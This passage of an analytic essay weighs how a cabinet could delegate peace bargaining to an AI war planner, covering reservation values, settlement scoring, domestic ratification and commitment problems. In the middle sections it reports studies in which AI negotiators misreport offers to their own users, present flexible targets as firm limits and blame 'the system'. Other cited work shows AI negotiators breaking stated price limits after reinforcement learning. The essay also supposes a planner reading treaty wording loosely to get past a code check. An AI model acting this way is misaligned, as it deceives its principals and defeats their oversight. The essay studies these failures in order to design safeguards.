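The planner may also misread the results of its own advice. When an assault it recommended succeeds, it raises both its estimate of the army and the bottom line. That is reasonable if it lowers them just as readily after a defeat. If it attributes victories to skill and defeats to bad luck, the bottom line will rise over time and the war will go on longer. Even without this bias, updating can be slow to correct for early luck. In Slantchev's model, a run of early victories over a strong enemy delays peace because the winner doesn't reduce its demands quickly enough.

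Southland could also exploit an updating rule. If it knows that the planner treats refusals as a sign of strength, it can refuse reasonable offers and make absurd demands to lower Northland's reservation point. Battles limit this bluff, since a weak army will keep losing them. But in Slantchev's model, weak opponents still get better terms than they would if the other side knew their strength.

### Safeguards

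Ministers can keep a fixed reservation point from becoming outdated by giving it an expiry date, so that a value of 50 lapses after thirty days unless they renew it. They then have to decide what the planner does if they don't renew it. If it keeps fighting until it receives new instructions, a divided cabinet could prolong the war by failing to meet. The expiry date also stays the same whatever happens in the war, so if the front collapses on the third day, the planner will use the wrong number for another 27 days. It would probably be better for the reservation point to lapse when an important objective changes hands, the forecast has moved by 10 points or a round of talks fails.

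An updating rule needs an independent check, because a planner that proposed an offensive is badly placed to judge what it achieved. A separate staff or AI system could make its own forecast. If the planner puts the chance of winning at 90% and the separate staff puts it at 65%, their reservation points are 80 and 55. Both would reject an offer of 50 and accept one of 85, but they would disagree about an offer of 70, which would go to the cabinet. This check works only if the two make different errors. Two AI systems that learned from the same military histories and read the same field reports may agree and both be wrong.

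Battles are frequent enough to test forecasts during a war, but it takes about 280 of them to distinguish an army that wins 56% of its battles from one that wins 50%, at the usual statistical standard. In the ten-objective example, that difference moved Northland's bottom line by 20 points. No cabinet will see that many battles in time, so it will have to choose between forecasters partly on trust.

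The cabinet could also limit how far the line may move, say to 5 points a month. If the forecast jumps from 60% to 90%, the line then rises from 50 to 55 instead of 80, and an offer of 70 remains acceptable. This protects against overconfidence, but the same limit does harm in a real collapse. If Northland's chance falls to 40%, its bottom line should drop to 30, but the limit holds it at 45 and the planner rejects an offer of 40 while the army is falling apart. Monthly changes could also add up to 30 points in six months, so the ministers should measure the limit from the last figure they approved themselves, not from last month's.

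Referral handles the cases that the other safeguards miss, and for peace offers it may take less time than it seems. Min's wars averaged about two periods of talks each. A single period can contain many proposals, and the Korean armistice talks lasted two years, but a cabinet could plausibly read every serious offer. It couldn't review every operation, which suggests giving the planner a regularly updated line for judging operations, since it needs an answer many times a day, but requiring it to refer every settlement offer to the cabinet with a recommendation. The planner would still have a great deal of influence, because the operations it selects affect what Southland offers.

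### Who may say yes

A settlement at 55 is acceptable if it is better than fighting on. Being able to apply that test doesn't give a planner the authority to commit Northland to 55. Diplomats have long distinguished acceptability from authority. An envoy may know exactly what terms the government would accept and still have no power to agree to them.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines "full powers" as a document designating "a person or persons" to represent a state in negotiating a treaty or consenting to it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need this document. On an ordinary reading of "person", an AI planner couldn't hold full powers, but a minister who held them could sign whatever the planner recommended without reading it closely.

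Suppose Northland gives its envoy power to bind the country but privately forbids any settlement below 50, and the envoy signs for 45. Under Article 47 of the convention, Northland can't use this breach to escape the treaty unless it had told Southland about the restriction beforehand. Secret instructions are therefore a poor safeguard when the person or system receiving them can make a final commitment.

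Ratification avoids this problem without revealing the number. The envoy signs an agreed text, but the state is bound only when the proper authority at home confirms it. That authority may refuse. The United States signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the Senate rejected it that year and again in 1920, and the country remained formally at war with Germany until 1921. An opponent that expects a second round of demands may also hold something back. If Southland thinks Northland's parliament will insist on 3 extra points, it may sign for 52 when it would otherwise have signed for 55.

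Some agreements leave no time for a check after signature. As Min recounts, the delegates in Korea signed the armistice at ten in the morning on 27 July 1953, and it took effect twelve hours later. For a ceasefire like that, the cabinet has to consent before anyone signs.

### AI negotiators with and without their users

Referral and ratification both depend on the principal having an accurate account of what is on offer. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how AI negotiators behave when the person they represent takes part. The study ran 11,200 negotiations with eight AI models in seven simple games, including selling a bicycle, dividing $100 and sharing out camping supplies. The same model negotiated for both sides.

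In the version without users, each agent had its user's preferences in its instructions and could close a deal alone. In the main version with a user, one agent had to learn the preferences by asking the user, who was played by another AI model. The agent could consult the user again during the talks and needed the user's consent before a deal became final.

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave real answers only before the talks, and there was none when the user gave only uninformative answers such as "I'll leave it to you". The preferences in these games didn't change, so the added benefit of consulting the user during the talks can't have come from replacing outdated instructions. The gains were largest in games about a single price or sum of money, and there was no significant gain in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods.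 A peace settlement with territory, guarantees and prisoners looks more like those two games.

The agents also became less honest. In 14.3% of games with a user, the agent misled or pressured its own user at least once, usually by misreporting the negotiation. One told its user that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.6% for one model to 50% for another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular planner. Untrue claims and other misconduct towards the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. None of this behaviour was measurably linked to better results.

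One effect was that the share of negotiations in which an agent presented a flexible preference as a firm limit rose from 2.9% to 17.4%. In one case the user had described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". If Northland's planner presented a hoped-for share of 60 as a firm limit when Southland could concede only 55, it might end talks that the cabinet wanted to continue.

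Much of the misconduct occurred even when the user was passive. Agents misled or pressured users who left everything to them in 8.6% of games. In one such game, the agent promised a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead and then blamed "the system". A cabinet that approves whatever the planner sends it could therefore lose the benefit of being consulted and still be misled.

Real ministers may behave differently from simulated users, and the stakes in a bicycle sale are much lower than in a war. The user's presence also wasn't the only difference between the two main versions, since an agent with a user had to ask for information that the other agents already had. Pan and colleagues don't claim to know why the behaviour changed. Still, the results are a good reason for Northland's ministers to read Southland's proposals in full before they see the planner's summary. That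 would protect them from a misreported offer, though they would still need a forecast of the war to judge whether the offer was worth taking.

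## Stating the bottom line as a number

The simplest instruction Northland's cabinet could give its planner is a minimum score, such as "reject any settlement that scores below 60". Negotiating software has used such limits since the 1990s. The planner would need a score for every possible settlement and one for no settlement, and most of the difficulty is in producing those scores.

### From a limit to a sequence of offers

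Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021) describe the usual arrangement in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*. A utility function scores every possible agreement. The reservation value is the score the agent receives if the talks fail, and the agent makes no offer that scores below this value. With the forecast and costs used earlier, Northland's reservation value is 50.

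The number also affects which settlements the planner proposes. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) works out the best sequence of offers for an agent that falls back on its reservation value if they all fail. In the paper's example, Bo has time to suggest one restaurant to a friend. Fast food is worth 0.3 to Bo and has a 90% chance of acceptance, for an expected value of 0.27. Sushi is worth 0.9 but has only a 20% chance, for an expected value of 0.18, so Bo should suggest fast food. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, a refusal matters less, and sushi becomes the better suggestion, with an expected value of 0.34 against 0.29.

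Suppose an agent can make two offers, worth u₁ and u₂, with acceptance chances a₁ and a₂. If its reservation value is r, the expected value of the sequence is:

a₁u₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂u₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)r

The last term is the chance that both offers fail, multiplied by the value of no agreement. In the table below, Northland can demand 55, 65 or 74, and its planner puts the chance that Southland accepts at 90%, 50% and 20% respectively. The middle columns give the expected value of making just one demand.

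| Value of fighting on | Demand 55 | Demand 65 | Demand 74 | Best single demand | Best two demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 32.5 | 14.8 | 55 | 65, then 55 |
| 50 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 54.8 | 65 | 74, then 65 |
| 60 | Worse than fighting | 62.5 | 62.8 | 74 | 74, then 65 |

A planner that wrongly treated failure as worthless would demand 55 when it should demand 65. Northland can therefore lose territory through an error in the reservation value even if Southland never makes an offer close to the limit.

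The algorithm starts with the best single offer. It then repeatedly adds the remaining offer that raises the expected value most, keeping the offers in order from most to least valuable. When fighting on is worth 50, it starts with an offer of 65, which has an expected value of 57.5. Putting 74 before it raises the expected value to 60.8, while adding 55 after it raises it only to 59.75, so the planner demands 74 and then 65. Florijn and colleagues prove that this method always finds the best sequence. With 1,000 possible settlements and ten rounds, it takes roughly 10 million steps, whereas checking every sequence would mean evaluating 10³⁰.

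The proof assumes that refusals carry no penalty and that an offer's chance of acceptance doesn't depend on what came before. Neither is true in a war. If Northland had to fight another battle before making its second demand, and the battle reduced its payoff by 5 points, then demanding 74 and then 65 would be worth only 56.8. It would do better to demand 65 at once. A refusal can also reveal something about Southland's strength, as in Slantchev's model, so the planner would have to revise its probabilities after each one.

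### Adding up territory, guarantees and prisoners

Once a settlement covers a security guarantee and the return of prisoners as well as territory, the planner needs a way to combine these terms. The usual method is to give each term points and add them up. Northland's cabinet might count 1 point for each percent of the province, 20 for a guarantee and 10 for the prisoners, and set a threshold of 60.

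| Share of province | Guarantee | Prisoners returned | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | No | No | 65 | Passes |
| 45 | Yes | No | 65 | Passes |
| 30 | Yes | Yes | 60 | Just passes |
| 59 | No | No | 59 | Fails |
| 25 | Yes | Yes | 55 | Fails |

Accepting the settlement in the top row is a serious mistake if the president would never abandon the prisoners. Under this rule, another 10 points of territory fully makes up for leaving them behind. Lowering the threshold would allow more such settlements, and raising it would reject good settlements that bring the prisoners home. A limit that no amount of land can offset needs a separate rule outside the score.

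Adding points also assumes that each term is worth the same whatever else the settlement contains. But a guarantee may matter more if the new border is long and hard to defend. Land also varies in value, since one part of the province may be empty hills and another may hold the gas field.

The threshold represents the value of fighting on, so it has to be on the same scale as the settlements. Suppose the planner expects more fighting to bring Northland 60% of the province on average and an even chance of a guarantee worth 20 points, but not the prisoners. That is worth 60 + 10 = 70 points, or 60 after subtracting 10 for the costs of war. If the ministers later decide that the guarantee is worth 40 points, fighting on is worth 70, and the planner should reject a settlement of 65% with nothing else. If it updated the weight but kept the old threshold, it would accept that settlement even though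 the ministers value it less than fighting on.

### Ukraine and Russia in twenty items

The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, a public tool, applies this kind of scoring to a real war. It is part of *Strategic Headwinds*, a series on peace negotiations in Ukraine from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The simulator lists 20 possible terms of an agreement: four on territory, seven on security, six on the economy and three on justice. CSIS drew them, with help from AI, from peace plans published since January 2024. Some terms are direct alternatives. For example, Ukraine could join NATO or give up its ambition to join, and Russia's frozen assets could go back to Russia or pay for rebuilding Ukraine.

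In a survey, policy specialists and people close to the negotiations gave each item two scores from 0 to 10 for each of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe (the EU and UK together). Satisfaction measures how well the item meets a party's core interests, and negotiability measures how willing that party is to compromise on it. CSIS combined the answers using Bayesian item response theory, a statistical method that here allows for differences between the experts.

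The user drags items into a draft treaty. Under each item, a green tick, red cross or yellow question mark shows whether a party supports it, opposes it or would negotiate. A chart plots each party's overall satisfaction and negotiability, and a red line marks the satisfaction level below which the party would probably abandon the talks. If a draft leaves a party below the line, an "Optimize Draft" button highlights items that might help.

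The red line is a reservation value for each party. A footnote attributes it to the BATNA principle but gives no forecast of the war for any party, so the thresholds are analysts' estimates, not figures from leaders in Kyiv or Moscow. Such estimates are reasonable for a tool that helps outsiders explore possible deals, and Northland's planner could use a similar survey to estimate Southland's bottom line. But if the planner also took Northland's own bottom line from such a survey, the experts would be deciding for the cabinet when the war could end.

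Negotiability is a useful addition to the simple points system. Northland's experts could give the prisoners' return a low negotiability score to warn the planner that ministers don't see it as something to trade. But the minimum applies only to overall satisfaction, so a draft could clear every red line and still contain a clause that one party would never sign.

A single item can also cover very different terms. In CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, experts scored Ukraine's satisfaction with a cap on its armed forces close to zero. The plan's cap was 600,000 troops, which could still leave Ukraine with one of the world's ten largest militaries, according to the article. A single score for "limits on troop numbers" can't distinguish a cap of 600,000 from a cap of 60,000.

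### Where the weights come from

Northland's cabinet could produce its own weights by asking each minister what percentage of the province they would give up for a security guarantee. Suppose three ministers answer 5%, 15% and 40%. The average is 20%, which none of them gave. Southland then offers 41% of the province and a guarantee, without the prisoners. With the average weight, the offer scores 61 and passes, because fighting on is worth 60. The table repeats the calculation with each minister's own weight.

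| Weight for the guarantee | Score of the offer | Value of fighting on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 52.5 | Fails |
| 15 | 56 | 57.5 | Fails |
| 40 | 81 | 70 | Passes |
| 20 (average) | 61 | 60 | Passes |

Two of the three ministers would rather fight on, but the planner would report that the offer is acceptable. To avoid this, the planner could score every offer with each minister's weights and refer the offer to the cabinet when the results differ. The cabinet would then see how much the recommendation depends on a number nobody is sure of.

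Software can also supply the weights, but its figures can look more reliable than they are. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, published in October 2025, used the AI model GPT-4o-mini to answer survey questions as the national leaders, asking each question 1,000 times and averaging the answers. If the answers had a standard deviation of 2 on the 10-point scale, the average would have a standard error of about 0.06. It would precisely measure how GPT-4o-mini answers, but the real leader's answer might differ by several points.

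The model scored Western help with Ukraine's rearmament as close to unacceptable to Moscow, while the experts saw some room for a deal. The model's scores matched the experts' view that NATO membership was ruled out for now and that Ukraine would not accept formal recognition of Russia's occupation. This agreement is only modest evidence that either is right, because the model relied mostly on news articles that the experts could also have read.

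### Models without a stated bottom line

If numbers are this hard to produce, a cabinet might prefer to describe the situation and let the planner judge when to settle. A widely discussed experiment seems to show that this would go badly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival powers. On each of 329 turns, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

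Eight of those options involved giving something up, even if only through a symbolic gesture or a ceasefire proposal, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. When models de-escalated, they reduced the violence but conceded nothing. Tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of the games.

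The rules make this less surprising. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. If a game had a deadline and reached it, the side with more territory won. The two sides had no way to agree on a division that left both better off than fighting. Armies suffered losses, but these didn't affect the result, and without costs of war the bargaining model leaves no zone of agreement.

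The prompts also gave a model good reason not to concede. In one scenario, allies had warned that they would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down. Another described a contest for mineral rights with "no partial victory". In a third, the leader was told that hesitating meant annihilation. None of the scenario texts named a settlement that the leader could accept.

The incentives may not be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models, so it wasn't simply maximising territory, but it still didn't try a symbolic concession. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. He also found that GPT-5.2's typical peak on the 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900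 with one, although the scenarios differed in other ways.

*AI Arms and Influence* is therefore good evidence that models may fight hard when their instructions treat backing down as defeat, but weak evidence about how a planner would act if it knew which settlements its leaders would accept. A better test would let both sides sign an agreement, count the harm from war in the final score and give only some of the models a reservation point. It would also need many runs with different wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

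### Models that break a stated limit

A model may not obey a limit even when it is stated as a number. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had AI buyers and sellers haggle over second-hand goods and other products. Each agent knew its own price limit and had instructions to check every deal against it. In some cases the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any sale would break at least one agent's limit and the right result was no deal.

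Five leading models from 2025 played 15,000 of these negotiations. When no deal was possible, buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of cases. Sellers' average rates ranged from 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1). The opponent made a large difference. GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer. A planner's average error rate could therefore be a poor guide to how it would do against Southland's best negotiators.

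The researchers also trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. Fine-tuning taught them to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for their results against GPT-4.1. The table shows how often each model broke its limit as a seller when no deal was possible.

| Seller and opponent | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
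|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B against GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| Qwen3-8B against o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |
| Qwen3-14B against either | 0.25% or less | 0.25% or less | 0.25% or less |

Each percentage for a single opponent comes from 400 negotiations, so 0.50% is two bad sales and 6.50% is 26. The differences between 0.25% and 0.50% mean little, but the rise after reinforcement learning is too large to dismiss.

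Bergemann and colleagues attribute the model's deals beyond its limit to the reward. Their formal description of the game makes such a deal infinitely bad, but in training, the part of the reward that measured profit was zero both for such a deal and for walking away. Only closing a deal could earn a profit, so the model learned to close deals. They propose an explicit penalty for breaking the limit.

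An agent can respect every limit by never agreeing to anything, so respecting limits isn't enough. When a profitable deal was possible, fine-tuning cut the larger model's success rate as a seller against GPT-4.1 from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 99%, though the model then captured much less of the profit. A war planner trained only to avoid bad settlements could likewise miss good ones, which would prolong the war.

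Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models more reliably avoid deals that are worse than no deal. Proposals need checking as well as acceptances, since Southland could accept a proposal that is below Northland's bottom line. The benchmark *TERMS-Bench* (2026) counts both proposing and accepting such a deal as critical violations.

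### When the floor becomes the target

A planner can obey its limit and still get a poor deal if it stops bargaining as soon as an offer meets that limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave AI buyers a budget and told them to get the lowest possible price within it. The buyers negotiated for the same products with five different budgets, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. Buyers with large budgets settled more readily and got smaller discounts.

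Part of that gap may arise simply because a buyer with a small budget can buy only at a low price. Some buyers may also have revealed their budgets during the conversation. But the result fits the worry that a model will treat "no more than $1,000" as "about $1,000".

Training can produce the same fault. Sengupta and colleagues gave their agent a reservation value, but in training they scored a failed negotiation as −1, lower than any possible agreement. Suppose failing to agree is worth 0.6. The agent can propose a deal worth 0.61 that the other side is sure to accept, or one worth 0.9 with an even chance of acceptance. The second proposal is worth 0.75 on average, but with failure scored at −1 it appears to be worth −0.05, so the agent learns to propose the deal worth 0.61.

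Northland's cabinet could reduce this risk by giving the planner a target as well as a limit, and by training it with the real value of fighting on as the score for failed talks. It could also enforce the limit outside the planner, using a few lines of ordinary code to block any settlement that scores below 60, however strongly the planner recommends it.

That code would still depend on whoever turned the treaty into a score. Suppose Southland offers 45% of the province and a promise to "consult" Northland in a crisis. The offer scores 65 and passes if the promise counts as a security guarantee, but otherwise scores 45 and fails. A planner biased toward a deal could therefore get the offer through without breaking the limit, by reading "consult" generously. To prevent this, a minister or a separate staff should score the text before the code checks it.

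## Describing a set of acceptable settlements

When the negotiation covers a security guarantee and the prisoners as well as territory, Northland no longer has a single worst acceptable settlement. It might barely accept 60% of the province without a guarantee, or 30% with one. Neither package is better on every issue, so both are bottom lines, and a planner given only one of them would reject acceptable offers of the other kind.

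The cabinet could list every package it would accept, but a set of rules would be shorter. Northland's three issues allow 404 packages, even if the share is always a whole number. The twenty items in the CSIS simulator, each either in a draft or left out, allow more than a million.

### Conditions, minimums and alternatives

A condition is a term that every acceptable settlement must include. A minimum is the least a side will accept on one issue. Alternatives joined by "or" let one term replace another. For example, Northland's cabinet might agree that a settlement must return prisoners and provide either a guarantee or at least 60% of the province.

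The table compares the rule with the earlier scoring test, which gave 1 point for each percent of the province, 20 for a guarantee and 10 for the prisoners, and required a total of 60.

| Share of province | Guarantee | Prisoners returned | Score | Scoring test | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Yes | 70 | Passes | Inside the set |
| 50 | No | Yes | 60 | Passes | Outside |
| 65 | No | No | 65 | Passes | Outside |
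| 30 | Yes | Yes | 60 | Passes | Inside |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | 40 | Fails | Inside |

A settlement with 50% of the province, the prisoners' return and no guarantee scores exactly 60 and passes the test, but it lies outside the set because it has neither a guarantee nor 60% of the province. The score lets the prisoners' return make up for the missing ten percentage points of territory, which the rule doesn't allow because it requires their return in every acceptable settlement.

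The two methods disagree about 142 of the 404 packages. In 112 of these, the score accepts a package that the rule excludes, usually one that leaves the prisoners in Southland. The rule accepts the other 30 and the score rejects them. Like the last row of the table, these include a guarantee, the prisoners and less than 30% of the province. The rule would even allow Northland to sign such a package with none of the province. The ministers almost certainly didn't intend this and were thinking of offers of around half when they wrote the rule. They could fix it by requiring at least 30% in every case. A planner could help find such mistakes before any offer arrives by showing the ministers the oddest packages their rule allows and asking whether they would sign.

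A scoring test can sometimes give exactly the same answers as a rule. It matches the cabinet's original rule if a guarantee scores 60 points, the prisoners score 101 and the threshold is 161. But those weights no longer measure what the ministers care about, so they would mislead a planner deciding how many lives to risk for a better chance of a guarantee.

Some other rules cannot be expressed as a set of weights. Suppose Northland would accept an alliance treaty backed by foreign troops, or the gas field together with its pipeline, but would refuse a settlement containing only the treaty and the gas field, or only the troops and the pipeline. The weights in each acceptable pair must add up to at least the threshold T, so all four weights must total at least 2T. The weights in each unacceptable pair must add up to less than T, so the same four weights must total less than 2T, which is a contradiction.

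A rule needs a target beside it, just as a minimum score does. The cabinet should also mark which parts of the rule are calculated and which are declared. Here the 60% is probably calculated and the demand for the prisoners is probably declared.

### The agreements that would win at home

Parliament may have to approve a treaty as well. Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a game at two tables, with a leader bargaining with foreign governments at one and with domestic parties, agencies and interest groups at the other. The "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would win the necessary domestic majority in a simple vote for or against. Rejecting a treaty means having no agreement, so members of parliament who dislike it may still support it if they expect more war to be worse.

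Putnam used "ratification" to mean any decision at home that an agreement needs to take effect, with or without a formal vote. The Japanese military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A trade union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme has, in effect, refused to ratify it. Northland's win-set might therefore depend on army officers who would have to give up their trenches.

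His best-known claim is that a small win-set is both an advantage and a danger. Negotiators can resist a demand by pointing out that they could never get it approved at home. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. But two small win-sets may not overlap. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but each time one government or the other rejected the agreement for domestic reasons.

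In the next table, territory is again the only issue, and Southland is willing to concede up to 75. In this example, stricter voting rules in Northland's parliament raise the smallest share that could pass.

| Votes needed in Northland | Smallest share that would pass | Zone of agreement | Share if they split the zone evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50 | 50 to 75 | 62.5 |
| Two-thirds | 60 | 60 to 75 | 67.5 |
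| Everyone | 80 | Empty | No agreement |

Moving to a two-thirds majority gains Northland 5 points, but requiring unanimity leaves it at war.

Putnam also distinguishes a government that chooses to break a promise from one that signs in good faith and then fails to win ratification, which he calls "involuntary defection". Northland's planner should consider both, because Southland's president may sincerely accept 70 and still be unable to get his parliament to ratify it.

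Divisions at home can make a win-set larger. Suppose package A gives Northland 60% of the province without a guarantee, package B gives it 40% with one, and both return the prisoners. In Northland's parliament, 45% of members would accept A but prefer war to B, and another 45% would accept B but prefer war to A. The remaining 10% would accept either but prefer B. Each package would pass with 55% of the vote. The arithmetic is Putnam's, and it may explain why a cabinet's rule contains an "or", since most people in the country like only one of the alternatives. If parliament had voted between the two in advance and instructed the planner to accept only the winner, B would have won by 55 to 45, and the planner would have rejected A even though the same parliament would have ratified it.

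Since a small win-set helps in bargaining, governments have a reason to understate the range of settlements they could get approved. If the cabinet gives its own planner this understated range, the planner will fight for terms that Northland doesn't need. The planner's set and the one diplomats describe to foreigners should be separate documents.

### When money makes a deal worse

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) found that adding a benefit to a settlement, which normally makes it easier to accept, can make it harder to accept. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the study. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they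 also refused to trade the issue for peace, however great the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

In each experiment, a random third of participants read about a peace deal that contained the compromise. Another third read the same deal with a practical benefit added, and the rest read the original deal with a symbolic concession by the other side, chosen to add no practical benefit. The table gives one of the two experiments for each group.

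| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
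| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The benefit made participants who weren't absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as a scoring system would predict, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The same thing happened with settlers when the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism, so offers of money weren't the only ones that absolutists found insulting.

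Symbolic concessions roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust at the deal, and the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, intense support for violence fell by about three-quarters. Participants didn't seem to think the deals with symbolic concessions were any more likely to bring peace, so greater optimism probably doesn't explain these changes.

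The deals were hypothetical, and someone who is less angry about a deal may still vote against it. The participants were also citizens, not leaders. Leaders may think similarly, since Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman, Ghazi Hamad, who wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent account of behavioural and brain studies, repeats the warning that material incentives may backfire with the most committed fighters, but acknowledges that ordinary calculation also plays a part in contests over power and resources.

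Northland's planner could do harm by trying to improve an offer. Suppose Southland offers 65% of the province but won't return the prisoners. A planner that counts money in a settlement's favour might propose that Southland pay the prisoners' families $2 billion instead. The families might take this as an offer to buy their sons, and a deal that was already unacceptable could also cause a scandal. The cabinet should therefore give the planner a list of terms that it may not propose to exchange for money. The cabinet should also specify which symbolic acts would matter, such as an apology, because a points system gives no credit for acts it doesn't include.

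### The dispute over indivisible stakes

Northland's rule treats the prisoners as all or nothing, and political scientists disagree about how often stakes in war are indivisible. Fearon thought they rarely are, but Powell recounts that later writers took indivisibility more seriously. Monica Toft used the indivisibility of territory to explain ethnic violence. Ron Hassner argued that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that other disputed land comes to look indivisible as a conflict drags on. Stacie Goddard argued that whether land appears indivisible depends on how the two sides justify their claims while they bargain.

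Powell replies that the two sides could still hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning the prize as war would. That argument fails if leaders care about anything besides who gets the prize and the losses from fighting. A moral absolutist might risk losing a shrine in battle but consider it a betrayal to stake it in a lottery, so there may be no lottery that person would prefer to war. Powell's argument still holds for stakes that are only physically hard to divide, such as a single bridge.

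Hassner's and Goddard's accounts also suggest that a government can create its own indivisible stakes. If Northland's speeches describe the province as holy soil for two years, its ministers may no longer be able to share it, even though they could have at the start. Each condition in the rule should therefore list its date, who insists on it, and whether they have ever considered dividing what it covers. Even the return of prisoners can be divided into stages, with the sick and wounded going home first.

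### Gaps in a written set

Northland's rule covers three terms, but a peace treaty may have fifty. Suppose Southland offers 62% of the province and all the prisoners, but adds a clause barring Northland from buying foreign air defences. The offer still meets the rule, because nobody thought to include a term on air defences.

The obvious fix is to count a settlement as acceptable only if the ministers have considered every kind of term in it, and to have the planner refer anything new to the cabinet. But every real treaty contains something new, and Southland could cause delays by adding trivial clauses. The planner would therefore have to distinguish trivial clauses, such as one about the language of the official text, from important ones, such as one about air defences, and it will sometimes get that wrong. An unnecessary referral would take an hour of the cabinet's time, which is less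 serious than missing a clause that could bind the country for decades.

A settlement can also satisfy the wording of a condition but not its purpose. "Prisoners returned" might mean that 380 out of 400 come home, that all of them come home in three years, or that they are transferred to a third country. A better condition would name the prisoners, set a date and require a body such as the Red Cross to confirm their arrival. But a condition this precise can exclude settlements the cabinet might accept. If one man on the list has died in captivity, Southland can never meet the condition, and a planner that applied it literally would keep fighting indefinitely. The planner should therefore also refer settlements that narrowly miss a condition to the cabinet.

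### Why enforcement belongs in the description

An offer can also meet every condition when it is signed and still be worse than fighting on, because it won't last. In a commitment problem, both sides would gain from an agreement if they could trust each other to keep it, but at least one will later have a reason to break it. No court can force a state to comply, so a promise is believable only if keeping it will still be in the interest of the state that made it.

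Suppose Northland's chance of winning is 60% today, so the zone of agreement again runs from 50 to 75. But two years of peace would let Southland rebuild its army and cut Northland's chance to 30%. Southland would then concede no more than 45, so whatever share Northland accepts now, it can expect Southland to force it down to 45 or lower. Fighting today is worth 50 to Northland, so it fights, even though both governments know all these figures and today's zone looks 25 points wide.

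In symbols, Northland prefers war now to any settlement when

p(now) − c_N > p(later) + c_S, or p(now) − p(later) > c_N + c_S

Its chance of winning has to fall by more than the two sides' combined costs, which are 25 points here. Powell proves a more general result, that bargaining breaks down when power shifts too fast for the gains from peace to compensate. The calculation above leaves out the two good years before Southland recovers, so it fits a government that cares mainly about the long run.

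Whether a given share of the province belongs in Northland's set can depend on enforcement. If foreign troops or a limit on Southland's artillery kept Northland's chance at 40%, Southland would still concede up to 55 in two years' time. A settlement between 50 and 55 would then be worth signing, and Southland would have no reason to break it.

Powell adds that some concessions themselves shift power. His examples are the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Northland's planner should therefore account for which 60% is on offer. A 60% share may be worth much less to Northland if Southland keeps the hills above the provincial capital than if Northland gets them.

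Long wars are one reason to take this problem seriously. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Fearon observed that after a few years the fighters usually know each other's strength and determination quite well, so uncertainty can't easily explain why they keep fighting. Wars between states are usually much shorter, averaging about fifteen months, and disagreement about strength may explain more of them.

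The second alternative in Northland's rule allows 30 extra points of territory to replace a guarantee. But a larger share gives a rearmed Southland more to take back, and nothing in that alternative protects the territory. A safer rule would require some form of enforcement in both alternatives. It would also specify what counts as a guarantee, including which country must act if Southland attacks, what it must do, how soon, and with which forces already in place.

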